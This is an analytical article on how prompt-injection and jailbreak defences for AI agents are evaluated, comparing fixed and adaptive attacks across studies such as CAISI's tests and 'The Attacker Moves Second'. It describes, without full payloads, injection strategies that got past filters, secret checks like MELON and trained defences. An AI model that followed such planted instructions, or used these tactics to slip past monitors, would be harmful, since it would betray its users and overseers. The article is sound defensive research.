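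The loss in performance depends heavily on the type of work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an undefended agent on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. In the study by Foerster and colleagues, the computer-use version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for many possible screens.

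### Checking the assumptions

Critics object that a guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions, which an attacker can violate. The audit supports this objection, since the guarantees of SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check did not cover ordinary role-play prompts from the internet.

Pratap and colleagues reply that a stated assumption is still an advantage, because an operator can check it before relying on the defence. Some of the six defences stated no assumptions, so the audit team had to work out what they relied on.

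This reply is much stronger for CaMeL than for smoothing. To check SmoothLLM's assumption, an operator still has to test attacks, because they need to measure how many character changes an attack can survive. They can do this for the attacks they have, but not for one that nobody has written yet.

CaMeL's main assumptions are about the operator's own system, including which text the planning model reads and whether the interpreter labels every value correctly. An operator can check these by inspecting the design and the code, without guessing what attackers will write. For example, the benchmark's 0.2% success rate would have made the multi-agent weakness look negligible, but an operator can see it in the design, because one agent's planner receives text that another agent got from an untrusted source. Such checks aren't easy, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features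 of Python make it difficult to establish strong guarantees about where information flows.

An operator who uses CaMeL still needs adaptive attacks to test what its guarantee does not cover, such as how often an injection can make the reading model return a false address.

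## Do results against fixed attacks predict results against adapted ones?

Fixed attacks take much less work to run than adaptive ones, so testers could often skip the adaptive test if fixed results reliably predicted adaptive ones. The success rates could differ, as long as defences ranked in the same order under both, or a near-zero rate under fixed attacks stayed low under adaptive ones. To check this, researchers have to test the same defences with both kinds of attack.

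### Eight defences on Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues compared fixed and adapted attacks against eight defences on Gemini 2.0. In their scenario, an attacker plants an injection in material the agent reads, aiming to make the agent send them the user's private information. They used three automated methods to generate injections. For the non-adaptive test, they built the injections against the undefended model and replayed them against each defence. For the adaptive test, they ran the methods again with each defence in place.

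With one method, injections built without the spotlighting defence got past it 18.0% of the time, and injections built against it succeeded 82.4% of the time. With another method, the two rates were 75.2% and 82.2%. Adaptation added 64 percentage points for the first method and 7 for the second, although the adapted attacks were almost equally successful.

So the forecast depended on which old attack the tester used. A tester who used only the first method would have concluded that spotlighting stops four out of five injections, while one who tried both and reported the higher rate would have come within about seven percentage points of the adapted result.

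Against some defences, the transferred injections succeeded more often than the ones built specifically for those defences. A defence can make the search for new injections harder, for example by blocking so many candidates that the attacker gets little useful feedback. Since a real attacker can use both old and new injections, the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of a defence's weakness.

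This is a good design for measuring adaptation, because the model, the scenario and the attack method stay the same. Other studies have changed more than one of these at a time.

### New attacks on an agent with no added defence

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested an agent based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its January 2025 technical post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, describes no added defence, so the tests measured the model's own resistance to injections. The upgraded model was much harder to hijack with AgentDojo's existing attacks than its predecessor was, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time.

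CAISI and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and chat environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

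The old attacks gave a bad forecast here. The new attacks may have exploited something particular to this model, or they may have been better attacks that would have beaten most models of the time. For someone about to deploy the agent, 81% is a bad result either way, but the explanation affects how useful fixed sets are. If the old attacks were just weak, adding the new ones to the set would make it better at predicting results for the next model. If attacks have to fit their target, testing the next model will require attacks designed for it.

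Testing the new attacks on several other models would help to tell these apart. It would also show whether the upgraded model was still safer than its predecessor, as it seemed to be against the old attacks. That can't be determined from the 81% alone.

CAISI also found that repetition raises the success rate without any adaptation. Across five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25 attempts with the same attacks. If a study gives its adaptive attacker many tries but runs each fixed attack only once, some of the difference in success rates will therefore come from repetition rather than adaptation.

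Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences designed for agents. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each one, which is strong evidence that none of the eight can be relied on against an attacker who adapts. The 50% figure alone doesn't show how wrong earlier tests were. A rise in attack success to 55% would overturn the earlier result for a defence that had looked excellent at 2%, but not for one already known to be weak at 45%.

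### Seven defences on two small models

A June 2026 comparison by He and colleagues gives the rates for both fixed and adapted attacks against each of seven published defences. They ran it on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using AgentDojo's tasks. Spotlighting and sandwiching change the prompt. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters. DataSentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check, and MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in its data.

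The fixed attacks were five standard templates into which the tester inserts the attacker's goal. The adaptive attacks were six automated methods that revised the injection in response to the defended agent's behaviour. The table shows the success rates of the best fixed and best adaptive attacks against each defence.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
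|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| Average of the seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |

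On average, the highest rate rose by 20.1 points on Qwen and by 11.5 points on Llama, but the increase varied widely between defences. With sandwiching, the rate barely changed on either model. With PIGuard, it rose from 5.7% to 50.0% on Qwen and from 3.1% to 35.0% on Llama, where PIGuard was then no better than having no defence.

On Qwen, how the defences ranked against fixed attacks partly predicted how they ranked against adaptive ones. Seven defences make 21 pairs, and in 15 of these the defence that did better against fixed attacks also did better against adaptive ones. Five pairs switched order and one ended in a tie. MetaSecAlign ranked first against both kinds of attack.

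On Llama, 13 of the 21 pairs of defences switched order between fixed and adaptive attacks, 6 kept their order and 2 tied, so the fixed results ranked the defences worse than chance would. PIGuard and MELON had the two lowest attack success rates under fixed attacks and the two highest under adaptive ones. An operator who picked the best of the seven defences against fixed attacks would have picked the worst against adaptive attacks.

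Small differences in the adaptive columns don't mean much, because each rate comes from 40 cases and one case changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. On Qwen, MetaSecAlign, sandwiching and MELON failed in 10, 11 and 12 cases, which is effectively a tie. PIGuard's fall is harder to attribute to chance, because it dropped well down the order on both models and failed in 14 cases on Llama, compared with 4 for sandwiching.

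He and colleagues attribute such falls to what the defences look for. Most injections used to train a filter like PIGuard give the model a direct order. The adaptive search found wording that described the attacker's goal as a fact or a decision already made, so there was no order for the filter to recognise. Against MELON and DataSentinel, it found injections that told the agent to complete its usual safety routine before carrying out the attack, so the hidden check did not detect the attack.

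This fits the results for the filters, and it may also explain why sandwiching changed so little. Sandwiching doesn't try to recognise an attack, so rewording the injection gives the attacker less of an advantage. But this doesn't explain why DataSentinel's rate rose by only two points on Llama, since DataSentinel also tries to detect attacks.

### The choice of cases

The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 of them, because each search needs many runs of the agent. He and colleagues took ten cases from each of AgentDojo's four environments, choosing only those in which a simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. Where possible, they chose cases in which the agent also completed the user's task.

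They say they did this to make the test demanding, but it also makes the two columns hard to compare. Suppose an old attack gets past a defence in 42 of 420 cases, or 10%, and all 42 are among 140 cases that are vulnerable with no defence. If a tester runs the same attack on 40 cases drawn from those 140, it should succeed about 30% of the time, which is three times the original rate even though nobody has adapted the attack.

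The row for the undefended model gives some idea of the size of the problem, because the highest rate rose there by 11.3 points on Qwen and 4.5 on Llama with no defence to adapt to. The rates for spotlighting and sandwiching rose by less than this on both models, so the study provides no evidence that adapting to those two defences helped the attacker. However, subtracting 11.3 from the 20.1-point average would not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the choice of cases may matter more for some defences than for others.

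For PIGuard on Llama, the choice of cases can't fully explain the adaptive attack's higher success rate. The best fixed attack got past PIGuard in 13 of the 420 cases, and the best adaptive attack did so in 14 of the 40. Even if all 13 of the fixed attack's successes had been among the 40, its success rate on them would have been 32.5%, below the adaptive attack's 35%. All 13 are very unlikely to have been among them, since the team chose the 40 by what happened without PIGuard.

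The share of users' tasks completed under attack supports the same conclusion. Under fixed attacks, the Qwen agent completed 33.8% of tasks with PIGuard, compared with 44.5% with no defence, presumably because the filter kept interrupting. Under adaptive attacks, it completed 65.4% with PIGuard, compared with 57.5% with no defence. The choice of cases should raise the completion rate both with and without PIGuard, but the rate with PIGuard rose by more than twice as much, probably because the filter no longer detected most of the injections.

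### Other differences between the two tests

The adaptive attacker also had more tries. Each fixed template got one run per case. Genetic Search, the strongest adaptive method, could run the agent up to 200 times per case, and a method that trains an attacker model could run it 260 times. A fairer baseline would count the fixed attacks as succeeding on a case if any of the five templates worked.

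The adaptive methods also searched separately for each case, so an injection could refer to the particular task and goal, while a template uses the same wording for all 420 cases. Some of the adaptive attacks' advantage may come from fitting the case, which an attacker could do without knowing that a defence exists. This was less of a problem in the CAISI tests, because the team measured its attacks on tasks it hadn't used to write them.

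All of these differences make the gap look larger, but the adaptive attacks also seem to have been weak, which would make it look smaller. The team selected only cases where at least one of six simple templates had worked without a defence. The models' replies did not vary randomly in these tests, so an attacker who tried the six templates in turn should have succeeded on all 40 cases. With up to 200 tries, Genetic Search succeeded on 23 of them on Qwen and 14 on Llama.

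Genetic Search did worse than simple templates on the undefended model, so its rates against the defences are probably too low as well. One reason may be that its instructions list only what the attacker can observe about the target and don't name the defence. The search had to discover the rest by trial and error, even though the study's threat model allows the attacker to know how the defence works.

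The results also depend heavily on Genetic Search, which produced every figure in the table's adaptive columns. Without it, the average of the highest adaptive rates would be 32.5% on Qwen and 16.8% on Llama, and the gaps would shrink to about 11 and 4 points. MetaSecAlign on Llama would look almost perfect, because the other five methods succeeded in at most 2.5% of cases. The best fixed template succeeded in 9.3%, and Genetic Search in 20%.

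Luck in the search also seems to affect the results. On Llama, a method called AutoInject succeeded in 7 of 40 cases with no defence and in 12 with the PIGuard filter. The filter can only block text, so the search probably found better injections in the run with PIGuard. The team does not give an estimate of how much any of the rates would vary if it repeated the search.

### What a fixed result can forecast

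A high success rate for fixed attacks reliably predicted a high rate for adaptive ones. For every defence in the comparison, the highest success rate among adaptive attacks was at least as high as the highest among fixed attacks, and all the defences that did badly against templates on Qwen also did badly against adaptive attacks.

A low success rate for fixed attacks was a poor predictor of the rate for adaptive ones. On Qwen, three defences had fixed rates between 4.5% and 6.0%, but their adaptive rates ranged from 25% to 50%. On Llama, sandwiching stayed at 10.0% while PIGuard rose from 3.1% to 35.0%. No single conversion factor fits these results. Assuming that adaptation triples the rate, for example, would have greatly overestimated the adaptive rate for sandwiching and greatly underestimated it for PIGuard.

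A low rate might be more informative if the fixed attacks were harder to stop. The tests on Gemini 2.0 suggest this, because one method's transferred injections predicted the results for spotlighting much better than another's. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also supports it. It reports that in the Gray Swan competition on injections against 13 models, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Jain and colleagues saw a similar imbalance between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

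Fixed sets usually transfer attacks in the less useful direction, from an undefended model, which is an easy target, to a defended one. If defences behave like models in this respect, a set of attacks that had each beaten some strong defence would better predict results against adapted attacks. This is still a guess, because the competition compared models, not defences. Such a set would also favour any new defence that works differently from the ones the attacks were built to beat.

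How a defence works may also help predict the size of the rise. In the study by He and colleagues, the largest rises were for a filter and a hidden check, which both try to recognise an attack. The two defences that change the prompt had the smallest average rises. The study covered seven defences and two models, so this pattern needs more testing before anyone relies on it. The rise for Spotlighting, for instance, was less than a point on Llama but 64 points in one of the tests on Gemini 2.0.

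### A design that isolates adaptation

To measure what adaptation adds, a tester needs transferred attacks that come from the same search, run against the undefended system with the same number of tries and on the same cases. Call the study's templates "old" attacks. The gap in the table then splits into three parts, where every rate is for the defended system and the number gives the cases:

measured gap = r(adaptive, 40) − r(old, 420)

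- adaptation = r(adaptive, 40) − r(transferred, 40)
- stronger search = r(transferred, 40) − r(old, 40)
- choice of cases = r(old, 40) − r(old, 420)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old attacks succeed in 6% of all cases and 15% of the chosen ones, the transferred attacks succeed in 35%, and the adaptive attacks succeed in 50%. Of the 44-point gap between 6% and 50%, 9 points come from the choice of cases, 20 from a stronger search and 15 from adaptation. A reader given only the 6% and the 50% could not tell this defence from one where adaptation accounts for nearly the whole gap.

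The tester should also run the adaptive attacks with the defence switched off. If they still do better than the transferred attacks, the second search may have found stronger attacks by luck. Repeating both searches several times would show how large that effect is. If the tester wants to know about attacks that work on many users, they should make the final measurement on tasks that neither search used.

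Most of this would take He and colleagues very little work. The 40 cases are part of the 420, so they could calculate the rate for the old attacks on those 40 from existing results. They have also run Genetic Search against the undefended model. Replaying the best injection from each of those 40 searches through seven defences would take 280 agent runs per model, compared with up to 56,000 for the adaptive searches.

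## What happened when twelve published defences were attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, choosing for each the attack that seemed most likely to break it. Against most of the twelve, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026. The rates below come from the October 2025 version.

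Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, not at random, so the results don't show what share of all defences would fail. They left out CaMeL and other defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside data. Attacks on those would be certain to fail in most of the test cases they chose. The team suggests testing such defences on cases where the plan has to depend on the data.

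### How the team ran the attacks

Where possible, the team tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used. It tested the two jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It tested eight of the ten injection defences on AgentDojo and the other two on simpler tasks without tools.

The team took 80 cases from AgentDojo's chat, travel and workplace environments. It left out the banking environment because it considered banking a less realistic job for current agents.

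For the eight defences on AgentDojo, the team used an automated search and a human competition. The search works as follows.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a selection of earlier injections with their scores and writes new ones, eight per round.
2. The program plants each injection in the case and runs the agent with the defence switched on.
3. A second language model reads what the agent did, writes comments and gives a score from 1 to 10. A plain pass or fail would give the search no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.
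4. The program stores the best injections in a grid sorted by length and diversity. Each cell holds only one, so the collection doesn't fill up with near copies of a single idea.

The search could query the agent up to 800 times per case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which at least one injection worked. Against filters, the attacker also saw the filter's verdict and confidence score. An outsider could get the same information by running the filter privately for three of the four, but not for Google's Model Armor, which is proprietary.

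For the other four defences, the team trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning and gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. The team also ran the gradient attack GCG against one of the four. The researchers checked all successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without actually succeeding.

### Seven defences on the same cases

Seven of the eight AgentDojo defences can be added to any model. The table compares the search with a fixed attack, AgentDojo's standard injection template, and its last column gives benign utility. The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

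| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Llama 3.3 70B, template | Llama 3.3 70B, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Benign utility, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% | 49% | 39% |
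| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% | 71% | 58% |

The search succeeded more often than the template on Gemini, by 70 percentage points with no defence and 71 with Spotlighting. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the search being a stronger attack with many more tries, and little from adaptation to Spotlighting. The study didn't measure adaptation separately, but its main claim doesn't depend on this, because a defence has failed if an attacker succeeds in 99% of cases, whatever the reason.

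GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the high rates. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences in the prompt made agents no more robust, but a drop of 28 points on 80 cases is too large to be explained by the choice of cases. It could still be due to luck in the search, which ran only once per case and gave results that varied a lot between runs. The team expects that more searches per case would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

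The table also gives evidence on whether fixed attacks can rank defences. On Gemini, 15 of the 21 pairs of defences kept their order under the template and the search, 3 switched and 3 tied on one of the two attacks. On Llama, 11 kept their order and 9 switched, which is close to chance. PIGuard did best against both attacks on both models, but in the tests by He and colleagues it fell far down the ranking once the attacks adapted.

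### Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO

Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and sandwiching, while the search succeeded about 95% of the time or more. The 1% is less typical than it sounds, because the full results show that it is the rate for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, the template succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the template's rate only from 30% to 28%, so a developer who tried the template on that model would have seen that the defence did almost nothing.

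Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Many of the injections that beat it presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task. Repeating the request does little to stop such an injection, because the agent follows it in order to do what the user asked.

The third defence in this group, RPO, is meant to prevent jailbreaks by adding wording to the prompt that keeps a model from answering harmful requests. A gradient-based search optimised this wording against a collection of existing and automatically generated jailbreaks. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

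The attacks that worked against these three defences were of the same kinds as those that worked with no defence.

### Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign

These defences train models on examples of attacks. One of them, Circuit Breakers, is meant to stop jailbreaks, and it trains a model so that the internal states that normally lead to harmful text no longer do so. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it on 100% of the HarmBench requests.

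StruQ defends against prompt injections by putting outside data in a separate type of message, marked off by special tokens, and training the model to follow instructions only from the trusted part. It also deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't close the data section early. The original evaluation tested whether an injection could make the model print a set phrase instead of the right answer. The new attack added a prefix to the data and made the model print the phrase in every case. Most successful attacks in this group imitated instructions from the system's operator. Deleting the special tokens doesn't prevent this, because the model can still treat ordinary text as an operator's instruction.

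MetaSecAlign builds on StruQ. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta SecAlign*, describe how they made the training examples. They took an ordinary request with some data, such as a request for a recipe with the name of a dish, and slipped an unrelated question into the data. The original model then wrote a good reply, which answers the real request, and a bad reply, which answers the planted question. Training makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one:

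margin = log( p(good) ÷ p₀(good) ) − log( p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad) )

loss = −log σ( β × margin )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, p₀ is the probability before training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the margin affects the loss. The loss falls as the margin grows. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the margin is log 4, or about 1.4.

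Chen and colleagues put 45% of the planted questions at the start of the data and 45% at the end. When all the questions came at the end, the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, including the user's. The data in the other 10% of examples contained a fake turn of conversation. None of the training examples told the model outright to ignore its earlier instructions, yet the trained model resisted such injections in the tests.

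On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues report a 1.9% success rate over 949 cases. Nasr and colleagues contrast this (as 2%) with their own 96%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1.9% was measured with the sandwiching defence added and on a larger set of cases. On the 80 cases, the template succeeded 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone, and the search 96%. With sandwiching added, the rates were 4% and 99%. The search therefore still succeeded far more often than the template when the cases and defences were the same.

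The training did slow the attacker down a little. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 37 queries to find a working injection for MetaSecAlign, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained it from. The extra effort could count as a benefit, but a small one, because 23 more queries are little work for a program.

### Four filters

The Protect AI detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, and Model Armor is a commercial service. On Gemini, the search succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and in at least 90% against each of the other three. The successful injections often looked like routine notes or company procedures and didn't tell the agent to disregard its user. A filter that blocked such text would also block many genuine notes.

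PIGuard had the best results of the four filters, but with it on, the Gemini agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would survive if someone tuned the filter to raise fewer false alarms. They write that all the filters substantially reduced performance on ordinary tasks, but in their table PromptGuard lowered it by only two points on Gemini. The drop may have been that small because PromptGuard blocked so little. It let through nearly all of the template injections that worked with no defence.

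Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 81% of the time with the Protect AI detector and 75% without it. The two rates cover different cases, so they don't show that the detector made the model easier to attack, which a filter can't do. The detector sometimes mistook the secret an attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it, and the team left out the goals where this happened when it calculated the detector's rate.

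Nasr and colleagues say that stacking filters doesn't solve the problem either. The table has no row for two filters together, but the team did test a stack of two defences by running each filter with MetaSecAlign as the agent's model. Replacing ordinary Llama with MetaSecAlign roughly doubled the number of queries a successful attack typically needed, but didn't stop many attacks. Behind PIGuard, the search succeeded in 61% of cases with Llama and 64% with MetaSecAlign, while the typical number of queries for a success rose from 45 to 93. Behind PromptGuard, the success rate fell from 99% to 95%, and the number of queries rose from 22 to 53.5.

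### Data Sentinel, MELON and the value of secrecy

Data Sentinel checks for attacks by having a detector model repeat a secret key, and its developers had reported that this check missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested it with two tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and whether it is spam. The attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do the task it had not been given.

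The trained attacker failed almost completely at first. Partway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved on them. By the end, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy in both directions, about as well as it would have with no defence. The detector missed the injection every time. A tester who had stopped early would have concluded that Data Sentinel was strong.

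The attacker did not need to know the key. The successful attack text redefined the assigned task so that the attacker's task looked like a version of it, and the detector still repeated the key. The key was a proper secret in Kerckhoffs's sense, but it protected only against attacks that stopped the detector from repeating it.

MELON runs the agent a second time in secret, with only a neutral request to summarise the tools' output. An attacker who doesn't know about this run has no reason to write an injection that behaves differently in it.

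On Llama, the search succeeded in 100% of cases with no defence. With MELON added, it succeeded in 76% without any information about MELON and in 95% when given the paper and the code. Over 80 cases, MELON stopped about 19 attacks while its design was secret and about 4 once the attacker knew it, so most of its protection came from secrecy. Some of the difference may be luck, because the search's results vary a lot between runs.

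The 76% also shows how weak that protection was. The agent behaves somewhat differently in the two runs anyway, and the search found injections that happened to work only in the real one. A defender who relies on secrecy has to prevent leaks and hope that nobody finds such an injection by trial and error.

A defender could try to repair MELON by changing the neutral request often, which would make it more like a key. This should stop injections that mention one particular request. But one of the injections that beat MELON on Gemini instructed the agent to carry out the attack only if it was working on the user's actual task, and to do something harmless otherwise, so it would probably have worked with many other neutral requests too.

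### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The organisers set 40 challenges, each with a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants saw the models under false names and didn't know that a defence might be running. They still produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON, which is further evidence against relying on secrecy.

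The team compared the participants with the search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, each a combination of a defence and a model. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with 800 queries per scenario.

This was hundreds of people against one run of a program. If 200 people attempt a scenario and each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

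1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

A group can therefore have a perfect collective score even if most of its members have low success rates. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues note that participants put more effort into some scenarios than others, and that the search would probably improve if they restarted it several times.

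The comparison does show that the search missed weaknesses people could find. In 9 of the 29 scenarios, a developer who used only the search would have found no successful attack, although at least one existed. For someone deciding whether a defence is safe to rely on, these misses matter more than whether a typical person beats the search.

The team recommends that AI companies keep using human attackers and tell them exactly which defences are in place. It advises academic researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, because they know the design best, and to release systems that others can easily try to attack.

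### Why more submissions succeeded behind a filter

The competition's organisers ran two challenges with the same user task and attacker goal, one with PromptGuard and one without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is a filter that can only block text, so it can't have helped the attackers.

This is because the rates divide successful submissions by all submissions, and participants chose what to submit and how often. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful injection in each challenge and deducted points for length, so anyone who had found a working injection had good reason to keep resubmitting it with a few words removed.

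Suppose beginners make 100 submissions to a challenge and 5 succeed. A skilled participant then submits 30 shortened versions of an injection that works, and 24 succeed. The success rate rises from 5% to 22% (29 out of 130), although the agent and its defences haven't changed. If participants did more of this trimming in the PromptGuard challenge, it could explain the difference. They may also have reused ideas from the undefended challenge. We can't tell from the published rates which of these happened.

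The tables cover five defences on six models each, and in 17 of the 30 comparisons attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. For the two filters, PromptGuard and the Protect AI detector, this happened in 9 of 12 comparisons.

The same caution applies where the success rate fell. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON may well have caused much of that drop, but we can't tell how much from the rates alone.

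### Limits and replies

Nasr and colleagues state several limits. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the 98% for RPO and the 71% for PIGuard don't show which is stronger. They also chose the attack separately for each defence, so a lower attack success rate could mean a better defence or a worse choice of attack. And they gave the attacker a lot of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

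A defence's result against one search is also a poor guide to how it would do against another. The Genetic Search by He and colleagues uses the same open-source software, OpenEvolve, and the same method of storing candidates as the search in the twelve-defence study. It broke MetaSecAlign in 20% to 25% of cases, compared with 96% in that study. The study's larger query budget probably isn't the main reason, since its search usually stopped improving within 200 queries. Differences in the target models and cases may explain more. Until someone runs both searches on the same agents, a developer who reports that a defence survived "an evolutionary search" has given too little information to judge it.

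The study's results support the lesson that a near-zero rate on a public benchmark doesn't mean a defence is safe. Nasr and colleagues go further than their data when they write that defences with such rates are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON were the only two defences with a 0% rate against the template, and they also had the two lowest rates against the search.

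In a later version of their MetaSecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues cite the study and accept its main finding, writing that their model, like all existing defences, is "still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They had also tested the larger MetaSecAlign model with GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients. On a simpler benchmark, injections succeeded in 47.3% of cases, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model. They consider an attacker with access to gradients unrealistic, but the search in the twelve-defence study succeeded more often without them.

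The attackers and defenders overlap for two other defences. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search experiments, is one of the developers of StruQ. Sander Schulhoff, who helped run the competition, wrote the description of sandwiching that the study cites. Their involvement makes it less likely that the team misunderstood or misused those two defences.

Developers of newer defences have begun to test against similar attacks. *SpanGuard* (2026) presents a defence that locates instructions in outside text and decides separately whether the agent may follow them. Its developers modelled two search attacks on the twelve-defence study and ran them against SpanGuard and an older defence, AttriGuard:

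| Defence | Evolutionary search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| SpanGuard | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| AttriGuard | 9.7% | 19.4% |

These rates are far below those for the twelve, but they don't yet show that either defence is much stronger. Which of the two does better depends on the search the tester uses, and SpanGuard's 0.0% under the greedy search would have been badly misleading without its 12.9% under the evolutionary search. The percentages would fit a test of only 31 cases, in which SpanGuard would lead by six cases under the greedy search and AttriGuard by one under the evolutionary search. SpanGuard's developers also ran the attacks themselves, and a team with no stake in the defence might try harder to break it.

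## When two success rates can be compared

Tests of a single defence can be as hard to compare as the results for SpanGuard and AttriGuard. If attacks succeed 80% of the time without a filter and 8% with it, the difference measures the filter's effect only if the two tests match in every other way, including how the tester counts successes and who judges them.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain when two success rates can be compared. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know what will happen to future patients, so they treat these percentages as estimates for a wider population. If the researchers had measured two-year survival on the new treatment and three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would be meaningless however many patients took part.

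### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate is also an estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define the probability behind it by three things:

- The goals are the range of harmful requests an attacker might make, and how likely each one is.
- The conditions are the attacker's knowledge, access and resources, including the number of attempts.
- The success criterion is the rule for which responses really count as harmful.

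For one attempt per goal, the probability is

α = P( the response meets the success criterion ), for a goal drawn at random under the stated conditions

Two success rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate (conceptual coherence) and if each rate is a good estimate of its probability (measurement validity).

To compare success rates with and without a defence, a tester should keep the goals, conditions and success criterion the same and change only the defence. The prompts can still differ. If the attacker may call the system 200 times in each test, they can write a different prompt for each system and the two rates remain comparable. But if the tester tries one template on the undefended system and runs a 200-call search against the defended one, the difference between the rates will partly reflect the extra search.

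Using an identical procedure doesn't guarantee validity, for instance if the filter's developer trained it on the test prompts.

The requests may also be a poor sample of harmful goals. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that some were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought that answering one of the ten requests listed under political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, but considered seven borderline and two fine. A sensible answer to a harmless request raises the attack success rate, and a filter that wrongly blocks the request looks like a better defence.

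### Attempts, goals and attacks

There are three common ways to count successes:

| Way of counting | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Average over attempts | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts |
| Any success in N attempts | Goals reached at least once in N attempts ÷ all goals |
| Any success among several attacks | Goals reached by at least one of the attacks ÷ all goals |

Papers often use the same name for different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" for the share of requests broken by at least one of many prompts, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best prompt.

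An average over attempts also depends on who chooses the attempts, which is probably why PromptGuard seemed to help attackers in the human competition.

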